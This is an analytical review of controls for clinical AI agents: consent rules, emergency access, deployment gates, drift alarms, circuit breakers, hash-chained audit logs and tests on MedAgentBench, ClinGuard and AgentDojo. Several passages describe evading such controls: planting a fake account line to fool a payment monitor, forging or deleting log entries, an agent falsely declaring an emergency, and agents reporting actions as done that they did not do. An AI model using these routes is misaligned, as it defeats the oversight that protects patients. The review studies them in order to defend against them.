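Suppose 1% of orders are harmful and each does 1,000 units of harm. If a delay does one unit of harm, as it might for a routine renewal, the left side is 10 and the right side is about 1, so the hospital should fail closed. If a delay does 100 units of harm, as it might for an antibiotic in severe sepsis, the right side is 99 and failing open is better. These numbers are invented, and no hospital can measure harm this precisely, but a single setting for every action is hard to justify.

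The case for failing closed is much stronger if the doctor can still enter the order by hand, because an outage then delays treatment by a minute or two instead of preventing it. This works only if the check applies to agents alone, since a check on every change to the record would also block doctors during an outage. Staff who have relied on an agent for years may be slow without it, so a hospital should practise working by hand. It could also keep the agent's order as a draft that the doctor can sign directly in the record system.

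### Consent rules and their conflicts

Refusing access to a record can be as harmful as refusing an order. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) addresses this problem for records that patients control through consent rules. Each rule permits or denies a health professional access to a record or a whole episode of care. Regardless of these rules, patients can always see their own records, and professionals can always see the records they wrote.

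In an ordinary XACML system, a new rule can contradict an old one without anyone noticing until a request depends on both. Muslim and Grégoire's software checks each rule before it takes effect. It rejects a rule that would deny a professional access to their own notes, or that contradicts an active rule for the same professional and record. It also looks for redundant rules. In a simulation with up to 100,000 synthetic rules, the check took less than 8 milliseconds per rule on average. Access decisions were also faster than in a standard system because there were fewer rules left to evaluate.

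The published definition misses conflicts between a rule for a whole episode and a rule for a single record within it. Suppose a patient lets a physiotherapist read everything from a hospital stay but forbids access to one psychiatric note from that stay. The check finds no contradiction because the two rules have different targets. When the physiotherapist requests the note, the published formula tests only whether a rule permits access. The rule for the whole stay does, so the system releases the note despite the patient's prohibition. The check would need to compare what the rules cover, including cases where one target contains another.

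### Emergency access step by step

Emergency access, often called break-glass, lets a clinician override a refusal in urgent care and logs the override for later review. The doctor on duty might need it, for example, when an unconscious patient arrives with a low oxygen level and the consent rules don't allow the doctor to see the record. Muslim and Grégoire restrict this access to records that seem relevant to the emergency.

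1. The doctor logs in and identifies the patient by a biometric, such as a fingerprint. Medical devices send readings such as heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure.
2. The software compares the readings with fixed criteria for each type of emergency. Here, they meet the criteria for hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen.
3. A fixed map links each type of emergency to labels on past episodes of care. Hypoxia might be linked to "respiratory" and "cardiac".
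4. An outside authority verifies the request and issues a signed token, which names the doctor, the patient and the permitted labels and soon expires.
5. The record system releases only episodes with at least one of those labels, and logs the use of the token.
6. The doctor receives a short summary of these episodes.

These steps do not use the patient's consent rules, so the rules cannot block care in an emergency. But a patient who has denied this doctor access therefore loses that protection for any episode with a relevant label.

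In simulations with 500 synthetic record items, the system released from 7% of the record for low blood sugar to 22% for trauma. Muslim and Grégoire conclude that the summary keeps essential information, but these percentages measure only how much the system withheld. Nobody judged whether a doctor would have needed the rest. If the penicillin allergy appeared only in an episode labelled "skin", the doctor treating hypoxia would not see it. A hospital could reduce this risk by including allergies and current medicines in every emergency summary.

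The system can also refuse access in a real emergency. A stroke may leave heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure close to normal. If the readings meet none of the criteria, the list of permitted labels is empty and the doctor receives no data. Access also depends on several devices and an outside authority all working at that moment. With traditional break-glass, a clinician gets access by stating a reason, which is checked afterwards. This exposes more data but has fewer ways to fail. A hospital that adopts the narrower system should probably keep the traditional one as a fallback.

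Only a health professional can make an emergency request in this framework. This restriction is worth keeping when agents are involved, because an agent that could declare an emergency could bypass any rule with a false claim. The framework covers only reading data, so if the allergy rule blocks an urgent drug, the hospital needs a separate procedure in which the doctor takes responsibility for the order and the log records who overrode the rule and why.

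### What an override rate means

Strict rules protect patients from errors that a busy doctor might miss, but each wrongful block wastes time and gives staff a reason to distrust the next one. A ward would probably soon stop using the Cedar policy that blocked 55.7% of routine MedAgentBench runs, regardless of how many of those blocks were correct. Researchers have tested ClinGuard and the consent framework only on retrospective or synthetic data, so neither has a measured override rate.

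A high override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose an allergy rule blocks 100 orders in a month and doctors override 90 of them. If 88 of the 90 patients had tolerated the drug before, the rule is too broad. If only 50 had, doctors are taking serious risks, perhaps because they have stopped reading the warnings. The rate is 90% in both cases, so the hospital has to examine a sample of the overrides to tell which problem it has.

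Wu and colleagues build such an examination into ClinGuard. When staff override a check more often than a set limit, the hospital loosens the threshold in shadow mode, and the new value takes effect only after clinicians have reviewed its decisions. The software tracks near misses as well as overrides. This process lets staff remove a bad threshold while preventing them from removing a good one just because they are impatient with it.

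A hospital can often reduce wrongful blocks without loosening the rule for everyone. If most of them involve patients whose recorded penicillin allergy was later ruled out by a test, staff should correct their records. If the record system has no field for the test result, the rule could send these orders to a pharmacist and still refuse the rest.

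## Deployment gates, version changes and audit records

The rules described so far apply to one action at a time, regardless of which model prepared it. If a vendor replaced a reliable model with an error-prone one, the rules would still treat the same amoxicillin order the same way. A hospital therefore also needs rules about which model may run. It has to control changes to the rules themselves and record which versions of the model and rules were in use when an order went through.

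### Checking a version before it runs

The simplest deployment gate allows a model version to be deployed only if a hash of its files matches the hash in a signed test report, so a passing report on version 4 cannot be used to approve version 5. If a vendor hosts the model and updates it under the same name, the hospital has no files to hash and depends on the vendor to announce the change.

A gate can also check the test results. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such controls, including release systems in which a policy engine blocks any update that misses a safety threshold. Many studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic production settings.

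In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) describe in detail software that governs medical models that a manufacturer keeps retraining as new patients arrive. They tried it on a model that predicts sepsis and one that outlines brain tumours on scans. A hospital could apply the same kind of gate to a language-model agent's test scores, although neither of these models is such an agent.

In each round, the software trains a candidate model and tests it on a fixed set of patients (4,067 for sepsis). It also compares the newest batch of patients with earlier ones by running a statistical test on each of 34 inputs, such as temperature. The drift score is the share of inputs whose distribution has changed.

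The gate then checks this list in order and stops at the first decision whose condition holds. Sensitivity is the share of sepsis patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients it leaves unflagged.

| Decision on the new model | Main condition in the sepsis test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 | The new model stays out of use |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below a fixed reference | A person decides |
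| Conditional approval | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 | The model goes into use with closer monitoring |
| Approve | None of the above | The model goes into use |

A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use has a sensitivity on the newest batch that is below 0.65 or well below its result on the fixed set, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. The gate can therefore approve a new model and raise an alarm about the old one in the same round, which would be a reason to install the new one quickly.

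The drift score needs large batches. Afdideh and colleagues tested whether it could distinguish patients at a second hospital from those at the first. With 200 patients per batch, the score crossed the 0.30 threshold for only 11% of the second hospital's batches. With 500 patients, it crossed the threshold for all of them, and it never wrongly flagged a batch from the first hospital. A unit that admits 50 patients a month would need ten months to collect a batch of 500.

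### When the new model fails and the old one is in doubt

In round 10 of the sepsis test, the gate rejected the new model and raised the alarm about the old one:

1. The new model had a sensitivity of 0.428 on the fixed set. This is below 0.65, so the gate rejected it. Out of 100 patients with sepsis, it would flag about 43, compared with 82 for the version approved in round 9.
2. All 34 inputs had shifted in the newest batch, giving a drift score of 1.0. This is above 0.90, so the alarm went off for the version in use.

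The operator then has no replacement for a model that may be failing. Going back to an older version may not help, because that version would face the same unfamiliar data. Afdideh and colleagues say this combination requires escalation to the regulator. A hospital would probably have to suspend the tool and screen for sepsis by other means while it investigated.

The investigation might find nothing wrong with the old model. Afdideh and colleagues created this failure by adding noise to every input and reversing 80% of the labels for patients with sepsis and 30% of the labels for other patients. If a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error, so the alarm alone doesn't show whether the model is failing or the records are corrupted.

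Rejecting the model also leaves the bad data in place, because the software in this simulation adds every batch to the training data whatever the gate decides. By round 10, the corrupted batch made up 25,000 of the 48,994 training records, and the next candidate would be trained on it unless someone removed it.

The brain tumour test produced the same combination with real scans. Models were graded by Dice score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely a model's outline of the tumour overlaps with an expert's. In round 9, the new model scored 0.714 on the fixed set, below the released model's 0.742, so the gate rejected it. The alarm went off because the score on the newest batch had fallen from 0.910 to 0.900. The alarm was supposed to show whether the released model was still safe, but both of those scores came from candidate models rather than the released one, and the candidates were tested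 on different patients.

### Small losses that add up

A gate that compares each version only with the one before can let a model get steadily worse. Afdideh and colleagues show this by allowing each new tumour model to score up to 0.019 below the last approved one. Every version from round 8 onwards then passes:

| Round | Score | Change from the last approved version | Change from round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
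| 7 | 0.742 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.723 | −0.019 | −0.019 |
| 9 | 0.714 | −0.009 | −0.028 |
| 10 | 0.706 | −0.008 | −0.036 |
| 11 | 0.707 | +0.001 | −0.035 |
| 12 | 0.698 | −0.009 | −0.044 |

If the gate instead compared every version with round 7 and kept the same tolerance, it would stop the decline at round 9.

The sepsis gate uses such a fixed reference, the first approved model's sensitivity of 0.723. In round 7, a candidate scored 0.702, which was above the floor of 0.65 but 0.021 below the reference, so the gate sent it to clinical review. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients, only 59% of the samples led to the same decision.

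The fixed reference limits the total loss since the first version, but does not protect later gains. The model reached 0.753 in round 5, and a later version could fall to 0.708 and still pass. A hospital could raise the reference whenever a better version is approved, but one lucky result could then set a standard that later versions can't meet. The main tumour test used a rule of this kind, with no tolerance, and rejected five versions in a row.

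The published sepsis results also contain an approval that the published rules do not allow. In round 8, sensitivity was 0.697, or 0.026 below the reference, which should have led to clinical review, but the gate approved the model. Afdideh and colleagues mention a "deferral" in connection with this decision, but their published rules include no such exception.

The drift thresholds leave another gap. A drift score of 0.40 leads to conditional approval, but a score of 0.80 is too high for conditional approval and too low for the alarm. At 0.80, a model with acceptable test scores would therefore get full approval and less monitoring than at 0.40, although twice as many inputs had changed. Afdideh and colleagues describe the range from 0.70 to 0.90 as a deliberate buffer that stops the verdict from switching back and forth. A safer buffer would keep the closer monitoring until the alarm is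 triggered. A solver could have found this gap before any model was trained by searching for a case where more drift leads to a milder decision.

### Changes agreed with the regulator in advance

Manufacturers of AI medical devices generally lock the model once a regulator has authorised it, and have to validate any later change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets a manufacturer agree some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the FDA's guidance of August 2025 requires three parts:

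- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the sepsis model on new patients with the same inputs.
- A protocol for making and testing each change, including the results it must achieve.
- An assessment of each change's effects.

Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make changes within it without a new submission. The guidance is not legally binding. The EU has no equivalent procedure for medical devices, although the AI Act exempts some predetermined changes from a new assessment.

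A gate can carry out much of such a plan. Its thresholds come from the protocol, and its decision log supplies part of the evidence. The gate also has to check that the plan describes the change. In this example, a new version of the sepsis model that uses an extra blood test falls outside the plan even if it scores better. The published AEGIS rules evaluate scores and drift, so the manufacturer would need another rule that compares the model's inputs with those listed in the plan.

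Afdideh and colleagues match each of their four decisions to a regulatory status and describe these matches as analogies. For example, they match rejection to a new FDA submission, although a manufacturer that drops a rejected model has nothing to submit.

The hospital needs its own gate as well as the manufacturer's, because a version can satisfy the plan on the manufacturer's test patients and still do badly on the hospital's. The hospital may therefore want to require a local test.

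### What a gate cannot decide

The measure that designers choose for a gate can matter more than the threshold. The area under the curve, a widely used measure, shows how well a model ranks patients with sepsis above patients without it. The corrupted sepsis model of round 10 scored 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first model, so it still ranked patients almost as well. A gate that checked only this measure would have approved the round 10 model, even though that model now flagged fewer than half of the patients with sepsis.

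A model with good sensitivity may still not benefit patients. The sepsis model in this test uses data from the patient's whole stay in intensive care, and one of its most influential inputs is the length of that stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. The gate approved eight of the 11 versions, but none could have warned a doctor in time. Although Afdideh and colleagues chose this simple setup to test the gate and say the models are not for clinical use, the result shows that a model can pass every coded check and be useless in patient care.

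The gate also does not check whether the test patients are the right ones. The fixed test set for tumours contained only patients who had already been treated. From round 7, the researchers also trained the model on pre-surgery scans, and from round 8 its scores on the fixed set fell. In round 11, the candidate scored 0.707 on the fixed set and 0.931 on the new batch of pre-surgery scans. The gate rejected it, which makes sense if the tool is for follow-up after treatment. A hospital that wanted to use it for planning operations might decide differently, and would need clinicians to choose the test set.

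Someone must also choose the sensitivity floor. Afdideh and colleagues based theirs, 0.65, on published results for standard early warning scores, and they describe all their thresholds as illustrative. A model at that floor misses 35 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Whether that is acceptable depends on how else the ward detects sepsis.

### Permissions that depend on performance

A gate's answer doesn't have to be permanent. ClinGuard gives an agent one of three levels of autonomy:

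- At Level 0, the agent only drafts actions, in shadow mode.
- At Level 1, a person must approve each action before the software carries it out.
- At Level 2, the software can carry out certain low-risk administrative actions without approval.

Each level applies to one type of task, one version of the procedure and one hospital unit. An agent might send appointment requests by itself on the surgical ward, need approval for nursing-home referrals there, and still be in shadow mode on the cardiac ward.

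People decide when to raise the agent's level, but software can lower it through a mechanism Wu and colleagues call a circuit breaker. The circuit breaker responds at once to problems with a single case, such as a referral that failed to arrive or a cluster of vetoes, and can stop an action already in progress. It also checks for problems that only show up across many cases, such as slower handling of patients who speak a particular language. It does this over a rolling window, normally seven days, and can then lower the agent's level but cannot undo what the agent has already done.

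The software also looks for unusual patterns of agreement between the agent and the checks. An agent whose every proposal passes may be working well, or may have found a way to satisfy the rules without doing the task properly. ClinGuard measures the mix of verdicts by their entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of cases that received each verdict. H is 0 if the checks approve every proposal, and about 0.33 if they approve 90% and return 10% for revision. The software compares the current value with the unit's own baseline, since a high approval rate is normal on a ward where the agent works well. H is also about 0.33 if the checks veto 90% of proposals and approve 10%, so staff have to look at the verdicts themselves to know which has happened.

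In the bench test, the breaker acted within a millisecond of its condition being met, but Wu and colleagues have not yet tested these triggers in live use. Lowering an agent from Level 2 to Level 1 also gives staff a sudden queue of actions to approve, possibly on a day when the ward is already struggling. A hospital should plan for that work before it grants Level 2.

### Detecting a slow decline

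A daily limit misses a small problem that persists. ClinGuard therefore uses a cumulative-sum test, which adds up small departures from the baseline until they become too large to ignore. In its standard form, the test updates a running total each day:

new total = max(0, old total + today's value − baseline − allowance)

The allowance absorbs ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds a chosen limit. Suppose the checks normally veto 5 of every 100 proposals, the allowance is 1 and the limit is 8. The total then grows by the number of vetoes above 6, and shrinks on days with fewer.

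| Day | Ward A: vetoes per 100 | Ward A: total | Ward B: vetoes per 100 | Ward B: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 (alarm) | 5 | 2 |

The test detects ward A's persistent problem on the fifth day and raises no alarm on ward B, which has one bad day and then recovers. A simple limit of 10 vetoes a day would have raised an alarm on ward B but never on ward A. These numbers are invented. Wu and colleagues do not give values for the allowance or the limit, or report results for the test.

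ClinGuard sets a new baseline whenever the model, the procedure or the policy changes. This avoids false alarms after an intended change, but it again lets small losses add up unnoticed. If each new model causes slightly more vetoes than the last and then gets its own baseline, the test will never detect the overall rise. A hospital could detect the rise by also comparing each new baseline with the first one.

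### Releasing a new version of the policy

Changes to the rules need the same caution as changes to the model. ClinGuard separates settings that a hospital may adjust from requirements it may not. Staff can change a confidence cutoff within a declared range if a safety board approves. They cannot turn off the checks on certain actions or stop recording verdicts, because the software rejects any policy version that does so.

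Before a new version takes effect, ClinGuard replays stored cases through it and lists every case whose verdict changes. Someone must review the newly blocked actions, and a named person must approve the newly allowed ones. The two lists have to be separate because the total number of refusals would stay the same if a new version newly blocked 20 harmless orders and newly allowed 20 dangerous ones.

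Suppose a hospital wants to exempt renewals from its allergy rule and replays 5,000 old orders. It finds 30 that only the new version would allow and none that only the new version would block. A solver can compare the two versions for every possible request, but it can't measure how often each difference arises in practice. The replay provides that information and gives the pharmacist 30 real patients to look at. But if none of them had a severe reaction on record, the replay would miss the most important case. Old cases may also lack a fact that the new rule needs, such as a kidney test that the old rule didn't use.

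The next step is to run the new version in shadow mode on live requests. The hospital can then enforce it on one ward before extending it to the others. If something goes wrong, staff can restore the previous version, but that doesn't cancel the orders that the faulty one let through, so someone has to find those orders and check the patients.

Wu and colleagues point out that every rule and threshold needs an owner, a review date and a decision about when to retire it. ClinGuard can record these, but the hospital has to provide staff to do this continuing work.

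### Experience from a payments company

Much of the operating experience with such releases comes from outside medicine. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal that controls which language models staff and applications may use and how much they may spend. The gateway uses Open Policy Agent and serves more than 12,000 developers. This account comes from the people who built it.

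PayPal runs new spending limits in shadow mode first, so that a mistake doesn't cut off AI tools across the company. When it replaced its old policy engine with Open Policy Agent, it ran both side by side and checked that they made the same decisions. A new model can go first to a short list of named users. A hospital could copy all three practices.

The gateway distributes its rules as a numbered bundle, so that every server applies the same version. If a server can't load a new bundle, it keeps the last one that worked. This is sensible for spending limits, but riskier for drug rules. If a pharmacist corrects a dangerous allergy rule and the new bundle fails to load on one server, that server will go on applying the dangerous version. The hospital should have each server report the version it is running, and compare it with the version the committee approved.

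PayPal's gateway also keeps handling requests if its monitoring service fails. Sasidharan and colleagues reason that a fault in monitoring should never stop traffic. ClinGuard, by contrast, blocks any change it cannot log.

### A record that reveals later edits

Both US and EU rules require logs, but a log is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. To make edits visible, ClinGuard links its log entries by computing each entry's hash from that entry's content and the previous entry's hash. This example uses four characters for each hash, but real hashes are much longer.

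| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, amoxicillin for patient 417, refused because the agent has not read the allergy list | none | a41c |
| 2 | 09:01, allergy query for patient 417, timed out | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | 09:02, amoxicillin for patient 417, allowed | 7be2 | d905 |

The entries show that the hospital's rule accepted a failed query as a reading of the allergy list. Suppose the patient has a reaction, and someone changes entry 2 to "list received" to hide the fault. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 19f4, but entry 3 still contains the original hash, 7be2. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. In the bench test, checking 100,000 entries took less than a second.

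A person with enough access could also replace the previous hash stored in entry 3 with 19f4 and recompute entry 3's own hash, which would make the links match again. ClinGuard makes this harder by signing each entry, so the forger would also need the signing key. Deleting entry 3 is easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain without it.

The hospital can expose both tricks by regularly sending its latest hash to an outside witness, someone the system's operators do not control. If the witness received d905 at 09:05, neither a chain that ends in 52aa nor one that ends in 7be2 will match. But if the hospital sends a hash only once an hour, someone could remove an entry made after the last hash was sent without leaving a trace. Wu and colleagues also call for storage that cannot be overwritten and a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff. They see no need for a blockchain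 within one hospital, where it would add cost without making the record more trustworthy.

### What the record leaves out

The hash chain protects entries from later changes but doesn't ensure they were correct when recorded. If the software wrongly recorded that the doctor confirmed an order, the chain will preserve that error. An auditor can repeat the decision using ClinGuard's snapshot and the recorded versions of the policy and the checking software, but has to ask the doctor whether the confirmation took place.

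Afdideh and colleagues likewise require their gate to record every score and threshold, and the reason for each decision. These details let outsiders catch mistakes. For example, readers can tell that the approval in round 8 of the sepsis test appears wrong, but only because the paper gives the model's score, the reference and the tolerance.

The chain also cannot show that the audit record is complete. If an agent writes to the patient record by another route, it leaves no audit entry, and the remaining entries still link correctly. To look for such gaps, the hospital can compare the audit record with the patient record system's own history of changes. An order under the agent's login with no matching audit entry probably bypassed the check. This comparison works only if the agent has its own login.

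## Tests of the whole system

Proofs and policy reviews examine one part of a control plane at a time. In a test of the whole system, researchers run an agent, the checks and a record system together and observe what the agent manages to do. So far, they have tested such control planes only on benchmarks, old records and simulations, and some of the best figures follow from how they set up the tests.

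### Violations and completed tasks on MedAgentBench

Hong and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the 300 MedAgentBench tasks in three set-ups. In the "raw" set-up, the model could use only GET and POST requests. In the "baseline" set-up, it had the eight purpose-built tools. The "guarded" set-up used the same tools but added checks that blocked any call breaking one of the 23 coded rules.

The ordinary tasks give the agent no reason to break rules, so the team also had a language model write adversarial tasks, in which the simulated user pushes the agent to break one. Combining 17 scenarios with the 23 rules gave 391 such tasks, and the team had the resources to run only 50.

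| Tasks | Measure | Raw | Baseline | Guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary | Runs with a violation | 39% | 23% | 0% |
| 300 ordinary | Runs the team could not classify | 9.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 300 ordinary | Tasks completed | 64% | 59% | 67% |
| 50 adversarial | Runs with a violation | 78% | 62% | 0% |
| 50 adversarial | Runs the team could not classify | 4% | 4% | 0% |

Some runs were left unclassified because some checks need a fact that the original tool calls do not include. To obtain it, the researchers paused the agent, returned to the moment before the call, and asked for the same call with the extra fact. If the agent still made a different call after five retries, they recorded the run as unknown. The share of raw runs with a violation could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 49%, even if the checks are accurate.

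The completion rates are more informative than the guarded violation rate, because they come from the benchmark's own grading and the checks could have lowered them. The guarded agent completed more tasks than the baseline agent, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). Its lead over the raw agent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). After reading the transcripts, Hong and colleagues suggest that refusals help because the agent can see from the error message which rule it broke and try a permitted action instead of finishing with a wrong result. Completion also rose on their car benchmark, from 59% to 72%. On the airline benchmark, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

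The guarded agent still failed a third of the ordinary tasks. An agent can fail a task without violating any rule, for example by ordering the wrong dose for the right patient.

### Why the guarded rate had to be zero

The code that blocked violations in the guarded runs was also the only means of detecting them, so any violation it missed went uncounted. The measured violation rate in those runs is therefore zero however well the code works.

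Suppose a bug makes the wrong-patient check compare only the first three digits of each identifier. The agent orders amoxicillin for patient 4170 while patient 417's chart is open. The check allows the order and records no violation, so the run counts as safe. A program that allowed every call would also report zero violations.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the zero holds "by construction". It is still a useful guarantee if the code expresses the 23 rules correctly and every call passes through it, because the agent then cannot break those rules on any task, including tasks nobody has tried. But the 350 guarded runs are weak evidence that either condition holds. The benchmark gave the agent no other route to the records, whereas a hospital might.

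An independent test would use a different detector. Clinicians could read the finished orders, or another team could write a program from the policy text and apply it to the record afterwards. If they found no violations, the result would be real evidence, limited by the number of runs. When the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level:

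upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate | Possible violations per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The calculation treats each run as one order. It applies only to orders like those in the sample, and an attacker would look for unusual ones.

Running more tasks is fairly cheap, since one pass through a benchmark cost Hong and colleagues about $80. Independent grading costs more, because a clinician spending two minutes on each of 3,000 runs would need 100 hours. Running the same 300 tasks ten times would not be enough, because it would mostly repeat the same situations.

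The Cedar replay of the same recorded runs is the closest thing to a second detector so far, but no clinician has judged which of its blocks were correct.

### Planted faults in ClinGuard

Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard by inserting faults into referral proposals. They saved one proposal, with its evidence and data, for each of 200 synthetic patients and 100 real patients from retrospective data. They then made five copies of each proposal, each with one fault, and ran the originals and the copies through the checks.

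A fault counted as caught only if the expected check flagged the altered copy and not the original. This rule is sensible because it gives no credit to a check that flags everything.

| Planted fault | What the researchers changed | Caught, synthetic | Caught, retrospective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | Removed the claim that a required step was complete | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Invented policy | Cited a policy and a guideline that do not exist | 99.0% | 100% |
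| Prohibited step | Moved the task past a checkpoint it had not met | 100% | 100% |
| Outdated data | Attached the hash of an older snapshot | 100% | 100% |
| False completion | Removed some actions but reported them all as done | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | | 91.1% of 1,000 | 87.4% of 500 |

The score for missing prerequisites was low because the original cases already lacked preadmission screening forms. The check already flagged those originals, so flagging an altered copy did not count. The software did respond to the alteration, raising its verdict from "revise" to a hard block in 95% of the synthetic cases and 91% of the retrospective ones.

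The exact figure of 56.5% is still puzzling. Wu and colleagues report that the check fired on all 200 synthetic originals, which should give a score of zero by their own definition. They may have compared individual violations instead of the check as a whole, but they do not say so.

Across the other four fault types, ClinGuard caught 1,198 of 1,200 faults. Wu and colleagues derived these faults from the specification of the gates, so a high catch rate is expected. For example, a gate that compares hashes should catch every wrong hash, and a miss would mean the software had a bug. The test shows that the gates work as designed, but Wu and colleagues say it does not measure how well the gates catch naturally occurring errors.

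The test includes only faults that ClinGuard has a gate for, though each type resembles a documented problem in care, such as staff closing a referral before anyone has finished the work. If nobody has written a rule about dialysis, for example, every gate would pass an agent's complete, well-sourced referral to a facility that cannot provide the patient's dialysis. If 40 of 100 real incidents involved faults without a gate, gates that caught every fault they covered would stop only 60.

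The 200 unaltered synthetic proposals give some evidence about false alarms. The checks for prohibited steps, outdated data and false completion never fired on them. The check for invented policies fired twice, both times correctly, because the model itself had produced malformed policy identifiers.

The bench test did not exercise ClinGuard's sign-off check, because none of the 674 referrals listed a required signature. This is an important gap for a hospital that relies on a doctor's confirmation before an amoxicillin order enters the record.

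### How long the checks take

Wu and colleagues also measured speed with 1 to 32 simulated clients sending referrals at once. The governance steps took 0.74–0.98% of the total time, and no transaction failed. In a separate test, they compressed a day's pattern of patient arrivals into 12 minutes, with peaks at the nurses' shift changes, and the share rose to 4.03%. The median time for the governance steps was only 93 milliseconds, so a few slow transactions probably account for most of the increase.

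These percentages leave out the redrafting that the checks cause. Whenever ClinGuard returns a proposal for revision, the agent calls the language model again. It made about 3.5 calls per referral, so if all calls take about equally long, roughly 70% of the model's time went on revisions. A hospital with complete records would probably need fewer revisions.

The measurements also exclude the time staff would spend on the cases ClinGuard sends them and the time needed to write an approved referral into a commercial record system. The tests ran on one workstation with a hosted model, so they do not show how fast ClinGuard would run in a busy hospital.

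### Temporal rules on recorded attacks

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules about earlier events without running an agent. It replayed recorded runs from existing security benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks a log against rules about what happened before and how long ago. The benchmarks had already labelled the attacks, so any that the monitor missed could be counted.

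The sources were AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks built from tool calls that look harmless individually. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

The rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o (70.1%), and 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). Three other monitoring programs found the same number of STAC violations as MonPoly, so a bug in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the misses. Because of the false alarms, Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules to choose runs for human review, not to block calls.

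Most of the false alarms come from information missing from the logs. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an explicit approval, because the user speaks only once, at the start, and cannot approve anything later. A rule that payments need approval therefore flags every payment. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs.

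Approvals are much more common when the agent has to ask for them. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark whose policy requires confirmation before changes, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain a user's approval before the change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot be used to measure detection.

More specific rules worked better where the logs had enough detail. For bank payments, the team replaced the general rule with one that triggers only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of 25 harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

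An attacker could defeat this rule by planting one line that looked like an account entry and made the payee seem familiar. This cleared 94% of the payments the rule had flagged. The researchers then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came back in answer to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked against this version, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. Without an attacker, the two versions gave identical results, so a test on ordinary logs would not have shown that one was unsafe. An attacker who could forge a lookup or take over the tool that answers it might still get through.

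A hospital's allergy rule could have the same weakness if it searches earlier text for "Allergies: none", because someone could plant that line in a scanned letter. The state machine for the allergy rule avoids this by recording a patient only when an allergy query returns a list.

The study also gives hospitals a reason to design their logs before they need them. None of the attack collections includes real timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a rule requiring the agent to have read the allergy list within the past hour. Kekatos and colleagues propose 12 fields for every event, including the time, an identifier for any approval, the source of the data, and the state before and after the action.

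The detection rates also depend on how the researchers classified tools, which they did by searching for keywords in the tools' names. At first, the fragment "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched tools for the messaging service Slack, so the monitor treated ordinary messages as approvals. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. The main tests used no hospital record tasks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such rules would catch a harmful drug order.

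### A simulated fall in incidents

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) reports that its framework reduced incidents by 56–63% in simulation. The framework, Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM), combines a register of a hospital's agents, a way to settle conflicts between them, limits on patient data, a policy engine, and automatic withdrawal of access when an agent is retired. No data from hospitals using UALM exist, so the researchers simulated three invented hospitals over six months, starting with 4, 10 and 22 agents.

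The simulation depends on three sets of assumptions:

- How often problems occur. For example, each agent has about an 8% chance per month of drifting outside its approved role, and a 6% chance of reading more patient data than it should.
- How many problems the hospital detects. UALM detects 78–92% when fully effective, a simpler framework based on US government guidance detects 25–50%, and a hospital without governance detects none.
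- How quickly UALM becomes effective. It starts at 50% of its full effect and reaches 97% in the sixth month.

Multiplying these assumptions nearly reproduces the simulated detection rates. UALM's average effectiveness over the six months is 78%, and 78% of the assumed detection rates gives 61–72%, compared with 62–74% in the simulation. The incident reduction depends heavily on the same assumed rates, so it cannot show whether UALM would detect that many problems in a real hospital.

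Prakash and colleagues also report that all 105 of their statistical comparisons were significant, but with 1,000 simulated runs per condition, even small differences between the assumptions will produce significant results. The reduction stayed at 56% when they made problems 50% more frequent and doubled the growth in agents, as expected, because more frequent problems raise the number of incidents both with and without UALM. They did not separately vary the assumed detection rates, which affect the reduction more.

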